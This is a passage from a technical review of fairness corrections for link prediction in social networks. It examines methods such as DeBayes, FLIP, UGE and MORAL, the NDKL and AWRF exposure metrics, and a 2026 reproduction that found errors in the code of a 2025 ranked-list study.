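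They also ranked the measures by how much each contributed to the forests' predictions. Assortativity usually ranked first, but neighbourhood diversity ranked first for the parity gap of the graph convolutional network on friendships. Even there, assortativity alone reached 89% of the R². A forest can use either of two measures that carry much of the same information, so these rankings are weak evidence about causes.

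### DeBayes, FLIP, UGE and MORAL

The six corrections included CrossWalk, which reweights random walks towards group borders, and FairAdj, which learns new edge weights.

*DeBayes* starts from a method that combines embeddings with a prior, an initial estimate of how likely each link is. During training, the prior includes how many links each person has to each group, so the embeddings don't have to represent this information. For prediction, DeBayes uses a prior that includes only each person's total number of links. On a small set of film ratings, classifiers could then predict users' gender, age and occupation from the embeddings no better than chance, with a limited loss of AUC. If one group has more links than the other, though, the second prior still gives links to its members a higher probability, so *DeBayes* suggests using only the network's overall density instead.

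FLIP, from *Bursting the Filter Bubble* (Masrour, Wilson and colleagues, 2020), combines DeepWalk with one model that predicts links and another that distinguishes same-group pairs from cross-group pairs. It trains the embeddings to make the first model more accurate and the second less accurate. On the 1,034-person Facebook network that Marey and colleagues later used for calibration, AUC fell from 95.1 with DeepWalk to 86.0 with FLIP. Adding FLIP's predicted links left the network 35% less segregated by gender than adding the true links did, compared with 9% for DeepWalk. But the network was barely segregated to begin with, so the nine-point drop in AUC came with only a small reduction in segregation.

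*Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces UGE, which reweights edges to imitate a network that formed without regard to the sensitive attribute. When there are no other attributes to consider, each edge's weight is its pair type's share of all possible pairs divided by that type's share of all edges. In the invented network introduced earlier, pairs of women make up 25% of possible pairs and 20% of links, so their links get a weight of 1.25. Links between men get 0.625 and woman–man links 1.25. The 20, 40 and 40 links then have total weights of 25, 25 and 50, the proportions required for parity over all pair types. Each pair type has the same weight throughout the network, so the reweighting does not help a person with no cross-group links.

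A second version adds a penalty when a pair type's average score differs from the average expected without the sensitive attribute. On one part of Pokec, a classifier could identify users' region from node2vec embeddings 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fairwalk reduced this to 85%, weighting alone to 82%, and weighting plus the penalty to 63%. Wang and colleagues left DeBayes out of the comparison because its link predictions were close to random on networks of this size, about 67,000 people.

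MORAL, by Mattos and colleagues, trains separate link predictors for different pair types and then adjusts the final ranking.

### Which corrections worked where

Training all six on the full collection would have taken too long, so Marey and colleagues used a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 networks per setting. No correction did best in all three settings.

On the political blog networks, DeBayes, FLIP and MORAL were more accurate and closer to parity than the other methods. Marey and colleagues think that random walks get trapped around the hubs on each side and rarely follow links between the two sides. In their account, DeBayes avoids this by giving hubs less weight, FLIP by making the two sides hard to tell apart, and MORAL by training a separate model on cross-group links.

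FLIP and CrossWalk came closest to fairness on the friendship networks, but FLIP's AUC fell and CrossWalk placed fewer true links in the top ten. Their fairness may come partly from poorer predictions, as probably happened with CrossWalk on the real Facebook network in Marey and colleagues' *k*-hop study.

DeBayes did best on the co-authorship networks, where it reduced both gaps. Marey and colleagues attribute the bias there to long distances between the groups, which random walks rarely cross. In their view, FairAdj and MORAL lost accuracy unnecessarily because FairAdj distorts the original graph and MORAL trains each of its models on only some of the edges. UGE was not among the best methods in any setting.

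Marey and colleagues conclude that a correction's success depends less on its strength than on whether it addresses the source of bias. This is plausible, but they proposed their explanations after seeing the results and did not test them. Each result is also an average over 256 networks, many of which have little homophily, but the account of two separate camps fits only the homophilous ones. Their explanation for DeBayes is also doubtful. They say that the method inverts the prior for numbers of links when making predictions, but the prior described in *DeBayes* still gives well-connected people a higher starting probability.

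The generator could properly test whether hubs explain why DeBayes did well on the blogs networks. Its setting for how much newcomers differ in their number of links makes hubs stronger or weaker. If the explanation is right, DeBayes's lead should shrink as hubs weaken.

### Why fairness varied more than accuracy

Across the 256 networks in each setting, every correction's fairness varied far more than its accuracy. The grid ran from no homophily to its maximum, so these results don't show that slight changes in structure can alter fairness greatly while barely affecting accuracy, as Marey and colleagues infer. Group size and homophily also directly affect the parity gap, even for a perfect predictor.

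The accuracy measure, AUC, may itself be less sensitive to how the groups are arranged. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* shows that the usual way of choosing test edges favours nodes with many links, so a method that uses only numbers of links can score almost as well as possible. On a Google+ network, Masrour and colleagues found that multiplying two people's numbers of links gave an AUC of 90.5, better than DeepWalk, FLIP or any other method they tried, but its predictions made the network much more segregated than the true links did. Within each of Marey and colleagues' settings, the rules for how many links newcomers make stayed the same, so AUC could remain high and stable however the groups were arranged.

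Despite these objections, a service choosing a correction cannot take a stable AUC on a new network as evidence that the fairness gains will hold there too.

### Comparing networks with the same homophily

Marey and colleagues used partial rank correlations to look for effects beyond homophily. They ranked the networks by assortativity, by another structural measure and by a method's parity gap. They then removed the part of the other two rankings that assortativity could predict and correlated what was left. A positive correlation means that, among networks with similar assortativity, those scoring higher on the other measure tend to have larger gaps. Because the methods all ran on the same networks, they tested significance by shuffling whole networks instead of treating every result as independent.

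Neighbourhood diversity, hub concentration and information flow remained correlated with parity across the methods and in all three settings. Their correlations with the equal opportunity gap varied in size and even direction between methods and settings. None of the corrections was robust to all the structural differences.

This is the paper's main evidence for bias beyond homophily, but much of it could reflect group size. Only α and β varied, so networks with the same assortativity differ mainly in how large their groups are. The researchers note that neighbourhood diversity responds more to α than to β.

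Group size could produce such a correlation. Suppose a network of 1,000 people has an assortativity of 0.6, and each group's share of the links equals its share of the people. A model recommends 10,000 pairs in exactly the same mix as the existing links.

| Group sizes | Same-group share of links | Same-group pairs recommended | Cross-group pairs recommended | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 80% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
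| 800 and 200 | 87% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.8 points |

The parity gap differs by a quarter even though homophily is the same and neither group has more links per person. Any structural measure that changes with group size would therefore correlate with the gap, even if it has no effect of its own. In the experiments, the gap could move in a different direction, because group size also affects how the network grows and what the models learn.

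The correlations for neighbourhood diversity and hub concentration are also hard to interpret because both measures have their point of equality in the middle of the scale. For example, a rise in hub concentration from 0.8 to 1 means a network is more equal, while a rise from 1 to 1.2 means it is less equal. Marey and colleagues read the correlations as showing that more unequal networks have worse parity, but a rank correlation treats both changes as the same kind of increase.

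The result still matters for the corrections, even if it is mostly about group size, because FairDrop and CrossWalk don't adjust to it.

### Networks the generator leaves out

The generator handles only two groups and undirected links, so it can't represent the five continents in the DBLP data, people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once, or directed networks, in which one person can follow another without being followed back. Many of the visibility problems in the earlier simulations arose in directed networks.

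Marey and colleagues describe raising β while keeping α fixed as a direct intervention on assortativity, but they say that a full causal analysis would need further assumptions. Raising β can also change distances between groups and the flow of information, so the experiment measures the combined effect of everything that changes with β and can't isolate the effect of assortativity.

The generator also assigns people to groups regardless of when they join. In a network that grows by preferential attachment, early arrivals have the most time to collect links and tend to become hubs. Women who enter a profession decades after men would therefore be at a disadvantage even without gender homophily. A small change to the generator would be enough to test the six corrections on this kind of structural bias.

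## Testing the corrections on ranked lists: a 2025 study and its 2026 reproduction

The tests on synthetic networks compared average link rates. But members of a social network see a ranked list and may never look past the first few names. Mattos and colleagues therefore argue that fairness studies should check which pair types appear near the top. They compared nine existing methods, including Fairwalk and FairAdj, with their own method, MORAL, which corrects the finished ranking instead of the data. Oldenburg and colleagues repeated part of the study in 2026 and found several errors in its code.

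### Three lists with the same parity gap

The network invented earlier has 400 candidate pairs: 100 pairs of women (W), 100 pairs of men (M) and 200 mixed pairs (X). Suppose three models each recommend ten of these pairs, in the order below.

| List | Pair types, from first to tenth | Parity gap, same-group and cross-group | Subgroup gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | M X W X M X M X W X | 0 | 0.01 |
| B | M X M X M X X X W W | 0 | 0.01 |
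| C | M X M X M X M X M X | 0 | 0.05 |

Every list contains 5 of the 200 same-group pairs and 5 of the 200 cross-group pairs, so the usual parity gap is zero. But list C has no pairs of women, and list B has them only in the last two places.

The subgroup gap already addressed the problem with list C by keeping pair types separate, and both the FairDrop paper and Nijdam and colleagues had reported this gap before 2025. It can't distinguish list A from list B because both contain the same pairs in different orders, so position is the newer part of the argument.

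Mattos and colleagues fixed the number of pairs of each type at the values that minimise the parity gap, then compared the worst ordering of those pairs with a fairer one. The parity gap was the same for both because it depends only on the number of pairs of each type, but their rank-based measure differed widely between the two orderings on all six networks.

Their evidence from trained models is weaker. Graphair, for example, had a parity gap of 0.00 on a credit network, even though the mix of pairs in its ranked list was far from the network's own. But the reproduction found that the code grouped pairs by the attribute of only one node in each pair, so it never compared same-group with cross-group pairs.

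Oldenburg and colleagues corrected this, but their version of the parity gap compares the average scores of the two kinds of pair within the top 1,000. Pairs at the top of a ranking tend to have similar scores, so this gap could be near zero even if 990 of the 1,000 pairs were same-group. The ordinary gap in recommendation rates would usually reveal such an imbalance. The criticism of the parity gap is sound, but these experiments understate how informative the gap is.

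### Measuring the mix at every rank

The alternative is NDKL, the normalised discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence, from Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. They developed it at LinkedIn to check the mix of people in recruiters' search results. For link prediction, it becomes

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\,D_{KL}(\hat\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)$$

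where π contains each pair type's share of the edges in the original graph, $\hat\pi_k$ contains each type's share of the first *k* recommendations, and *Z* is the sum of the weights. As in FairEGM, the divergence is zero if the two mixes match. Early ranks have larger weights and also belong to every later prefix, so they count twice over.

In the invented network, 20% of links join two women, 40% two men and 40% a woman and a man. The first five places of list A match this mix exactly, so the divergence at rank 5 is zero, compared with 0.24 for lists B and C. Over all ten ranks, the NDKL is 0.25 for list A, 0.36 for B and 0.38 for C.

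NDKL penalizes leaving women's pairs out entirely only slightly more than putting them last. The first place alone also adds 0.20 to each score, because a single pair can't reflect a mix of three types. In a list of 1,000, the first place adds less than 0.01, so scores for lists of different lengths aren't comparable. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) points out that NDKL is zero only if every prefix matches the target, which is impossible when the target contains more than one type.

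Scores from different networks aren't fully comparable either. Mattos and colleagues show that the maximum score is the negative natural logarithm of the rarest type's share. The maximum is 4.6 if the rarest type has 1% of the edges, as in the credit network, and 1.5 if it has 22%. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* (2022) prefers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has the same upper limit for every network.

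### MORAL: one predictor per pair type

MORAL trains a separate GNN for each pair type, using only edges of that type. Mattos and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. If two people from different groups occupy matching positions in the network, an ordinary GNN gives them nearly the same embedding and can't treat their links to a third person differently. (This assumes that their features are also alike.)

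Each predictor sorts its own candidates. MORAL then fills the final list one place at a time:

1. It takes the best remaining pair of each type.
2. For each of these pairs, it calculates what the list's mix would be after adding it.
3. It adds the pair that brings the mix closest to π, as measured by the same divergence that NDKL uses.

With the 20/40/40 target, the list repeats the pattern M X W M X until a type runs out of candidates. Until then, the order of types depends only on the target, and the scores only decide which pair of the required type fills each position. MORAL would therefore have the same NDKL with random scores as with excellent ones. In the reproduction, its NDKL was the same in all three runs to four decimal places.

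This makes NDKL a poor test of MORAL. It would be more useful to measure how much the merge reduces precision and whether the suggestions are equally good for every pair type. Separate predictors could harm the smallest group, because its model has the fewest edges to learn from. Neither study reports precision by pair type.

### The reproduced scores

The reproduction used six networks. Two of them, built from German and credit records, connect people mostly by the similarity of their records rather than by friendship. The other four are a Facebook network, Twitter connections between NBA basketball players, and two samples of Pokec. Oldenburg and colleagues trained each method three times and took the 1,000 highest-ranked pairs in the whole network.

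They compared MORAL with Fairwalk, FairAdj and DetConstSort, a re-ranker from LinkedIn that tries to keep each type above a minimum share at every rank. If a type's target is 40%, at least four of the first ten places should go to it. DetConstSort used the same separate predictors as MORAL. Each cell in the table gives precision, then NDKL.

| Network and attribute | Fairwalk | FairAdj | DetConstSort | MORAL |
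|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, age | 1.00, 0.02 | out of memory | 1.00, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Facebook, gender | 0.92, 0.02 | 0.94, 0.02 | 0.97, 0.02 | 0.97, 0.01 |
| German, gender | 0.85, 0.03 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.02 | 0.95, 0.01 |
| NBA, nationality | 0.53, 0.03 | 0.52, 0.04 | 0.75, 0.01 | 0.75, 0.01 |
| Pokec-n, gender | 1.00, 0.03 | out of memory | 1.00, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.01 |
| Pokec-z, gender | 1.00, 0.03 | out of memory | 1.00, 0.03 | 1.00, 0.01 |

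MORAL had the lowest NDKL, or tied for the lowest, on every network, and only FairAdj on the German data had higher precision. FairAdj ran out of memory on the three largest networks, which have 30,000 to 68,000 nodes.

All the NDKL values are low, mainly because of how the researchers built the test. They mixed the hidden links with unlinked pairs in the same proportions of pair types, so the pool of candidates already had the target mix. By a rough calculation, shuffling such a pool at random would give an NDKL of about 0.02 when all three pair types are common, which is close to Fairwalk's 0.02 to 0.03. On a real service, the candidates would include all unlinked pairs, whose mix can be very different, so a method would have more imbalance to correct.

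The test was also easy because the methods only had to separate hidden links from a small sample of non-links. Finding those links among all possible pairs, of which Pokec-n has about 2.2 billion, is much harder. The three methods that could run on the largest networks all reached a precision of 1.00 on them, so these results can't show which of the three is most accurate.

Users also wouldn't see a single list of 1,000 pairs for a whole network. The measure gives little exposure to a pair in 900th place, even though that pair could be the first suggestion on someone's own list. Calculating exposure from each user's list would come closer to what people see.

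### Fairwalk and MORAL on the basketball network

The largest difference in precision was on the NBA network, where Fairwalk had 0.53 and MORAL 0.75. If the test had equal numbers of links and non-links, as is common, guessing would give 0.50, which would mean that Fairwalk and FairAdj learned almost nothing useful about these links.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the fairness corrections. Fairwalk uses only the network's links, whereas MORAL also uses 95 features for each player. FairAdj has access to the features too, so the features can't explain everything, but it uses a different model and training schedule. The comparison doesn't include ordinary node2vec or an ordinary GNN, which would show how much each correction reduces precision.

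MORAL's precision of 0.75 is also hard to interpret. Oldenburg and colleagues say they tested on 10% of the edges, which would be about 743 links. The highest possible precision for a list of 1,000 pairs would then be about 0.74, so MORAL would have found practically every hidden link. The original study tested on 20%. If the reproduction did too, a quarter of MORAL's suggestions were wrong even though there were enough hidden links to fill the list.

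The researchers added NDCG to check whether the correct pairs were near the top of each list. But Fairwalk's reported NDCG of 0.875 on the NBA network is too high for the usual definition. With a precision of 0.53, its NDCG couldn't exceed about 0.76, even if there were only 743 links to find and all the correct pairs came first. The program seems to have compared each list with the best possible order of the same 1,000 pairs. Scored that way, a random order would give Fairwalk about 0.88 and MORAL about 0.95. MORAL's reported 0.960 is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' view that MORAL preserves quality at the top.

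### Errors in the code

Oldenburg and colleagues found that the published program differed from the 2025 paper in several ways:

- It calculated the target mix from the groups of individual people instead of from pair types.
- It calculated the parity gap from the attribute of one person in each pair.
- MORAL's merge step used raw counts where the divergence requires proportions.
- The text, tables and code disagreed about whether the sensitive attribute on Pokec was gender or region.
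- The code for NDKL and for splitting the data was missing. The NDKL code that the original team later supplied had an extra normalising term and calculated the divergence differently from the paper.

The project page by Mattos and colleagues has another version of the merge. It chooses each place's pair type at random, with probabilities based on how many pairs of each type are still needed. The full list ends up with about the right mix, but the mix in the first few places, which the method is meant to protect, can differ from it.

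On Pokec, the share of friendships that are cross-group depends heavily on which attribute defines the groups. The original paper labels the attribute gender but reports that only 5% of friendships are cross-group, whereas the reproduction found about 55% using gender. The 5% figure is almost certainly for region, so the two studies' fairness scores on Pokec may be based on different attributes.

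Some precision scores changed dramatically.

| Method and network | Precision in the original | Precision in the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FairAdj, Facebook | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| FairAdj, German | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| DetConstSort, Facebook | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Fairwalk, German | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| MORAL, Facebook | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MORAL, NBA | 0.80 | 0.75 |

MORAL's lead over FairAdj shrank from 53 points to 3 on Facebook, and on the German data it went from 42 points ahead to 4 behind. Even guessing would find many of the links in a test like this, so a precision of 0.00 should have been a warning. The original table therefore can't support the conclusion that changing edge weights ruins accuracy while re-ranking preserves it.

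The errors listed above mostly concern fairness measures and the merge, so they don't directly explain FairAdj's low precision. Oldenburg and colleagues blame differences between the two studies mainly on missing details in the published code. Where the instructions were ambiguous, they say they chose settings that improved performance, so their study is partly a new experiment. It also appears to swap the original scores for Credit and Facebook when listing the changes in MORAL's NDKL. Using the scores in the original table, NDKL fell by about 0.01 on Credit and 0.03 on Facebook, not 0.04 and zero.

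Readers comparing published corrections have reason to distrust a method's score when it comes only from a paper proposing a competing method. FairAdj's AUC on Cora had already varied widely between studies. Rerunning each method with its original code on a dataset from its own paper would catch many of these failures.

### A second measure of exposure

MORAL optimises the divergence inside NDKL, so Oldenburg and colleagues added a measure that it doesn't optimise directly. Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) adds up the position weights of each pair type and divides by the total to get the type's share of exposure. It then adds up the absolute differences between these shares and the target:

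$$\text{AWRF} = \sum_j |\epsilon_j - \pi_j|$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is the exposure share of pair type *j*. Lists A, B and C have values of 0.09, 0.14 and 0.40. Unlike NDKL, AWRF clearly separates the list with no women's pairs from the one that puts them last. Half its value is the share of exposure that would have to move from one type to another, which also makes it easier to interpret.

MORAL's AWRF was between 0.001 and 0.003. Fairwalk's ranged from 0.011 on Credit to 0.084 on the NBA data, so about 4% of exposure there went to the wrong pair types. FairAdj's was between 0.016 and 0.081 on the networks it could handle. MORAL's advantage therefore doesn't depend on NDKL. But its merge fixes the order of pair types in advance, so it should do well on any measure that compares exposure with the same target.

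A test on eight networks compared MORAL's separate predictors before and after the merge. Average NDKL fell from 0.020 to 0.007, and average AWRF fell from 0.026 to 0.002. The values before the merge are about what a random order would give, so the merge mainly removed chance variation. The researchers don't report precision before the merge, so its effect on precision is unknown.

DetConstSort's results are suspicious. Its AWRF on the Pokec networks was about 0.12, compared with about 0.03 for the same predictors without re-ranking. A list of 1,000 that kept all three types above their minimums at every rank couldn't have an AWRF much above 0.03. The re-ranker evidently didn't work as intended there, so its comparison with MORAL is weak evidence of which method is better.

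### Varying homophily and the number of groups

To test the effect of homophily, Oldenburg and colleagues generated directed networks of 1,000 people in which the minority made up 5% to 50%. They varied each group's homophily separately and gave people random features with no information about their group. MORAL's precision was much lower than on the real networks and tended to fall as homophily rose. They suggest that at higher homophily, its separate predictors have too few edges of some types to learn from.

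NDKL and AWRF were highest when about 60% of edges were same-group. The researchers conclude that exposure problems are easiest to find in networks with intermediate homophily and suggest starting audits there. A simpler explanation is that MORAL's NDKL depends on the target mix, and the first positions in the ranking fit that mix worst when no pair type is much more common than the others. If the three pair types were equally common, 67% of edges would be same-group, which is close to the observed peak.

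The real networks fit this explanation. MORAL's NDKL was highest on Facebook (0.0084), where the most common pair type makes up 44% of the edges, and lowest on Credit (0.0038), where the share is 87%. Across all eight networks, NDKL fell as that share rose. The peak therefore seems to come from how NDKL is calculated, and is no reason to audit one kind of network before another.

The last test divided people in a credit network into up to ten age groups, and ten groups make 55 pair types. Precision stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, but both exposure measures got worse. Some of that was unavoidable because 55 types can't all appear in the first ten places, and the researchers accept that part of the rise in NDKL comes from the measure itself. The method also needs 55 predictors. In the original study, Mattos and colleagues avoided training a predictor for every pair type on Cora by training one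 model for each of its seven topics. MORAL's NDKL on Cora was 0.047, only slightly better than Fairwalk's 0.052, but its precision was much higher (0.72 against 0.51).

### Fidelity to an unequal network

The main objection to both studies is that they treat the existing network as the target. If men have twice as many links to each other as women do, a list with a perfect score keeps that ratio. A correction that deliberately recommends more links between groups therefore scores worse.

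In the invented network, a list of 1,000 with the parity mix (25% pairs of women, 25% pairs of men and 50% mixed pairs) would have an NDKL of about 0.06, a worse score than any method had in the reproduction. Fairwalk's low NDKL therefore shows only that its lists stayed close to the original mix, not that it corrected anything.

NDKL also does not show which way a list departs from the target. If the target is 40% mixed pairs, a long list with 50% has a divergence of 0.020 and one with 30% has 0.022 (assuming the other types keep their relative sizes). The first list brings the groups together more than the existing network does, and the second less. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022) make the same criticism of a closely related measure in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*. Reporting each pair type's actual share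 of exposure next to its target would show the direction.

Oldenburg and colleagues describe the aim of this target as not amplifying existing bias, and say that a low NDKL doesn't show that a ranking is fair in any wider sense. Like any fidelity target, it is hard to defend where one group was kept out. If the original Pokec tests did use region, MORAL's target was a list in which 95% of pairs came from the same region.

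Geyik and colleagues allow the target to reflect a population, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment instead of the existing network. When LinkedIn used their approach to re-rank recruiters' search results, searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no significant change in business measures. But LinkedIn was ranking individual candidates, and suggestions of links between people may be harder to change without a tradeoff.

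Changing only π could make MORAL target a different mix. Neither study tested this, and the small loss of accuracy they report may not hold for other mixes. The hidden links have nearly the same mix as the existing ones, so a list that keeps this mix can be made up entirely of correct suggestions. A list with the parity mix may have to include some wrong ones, as it did in the invented network.
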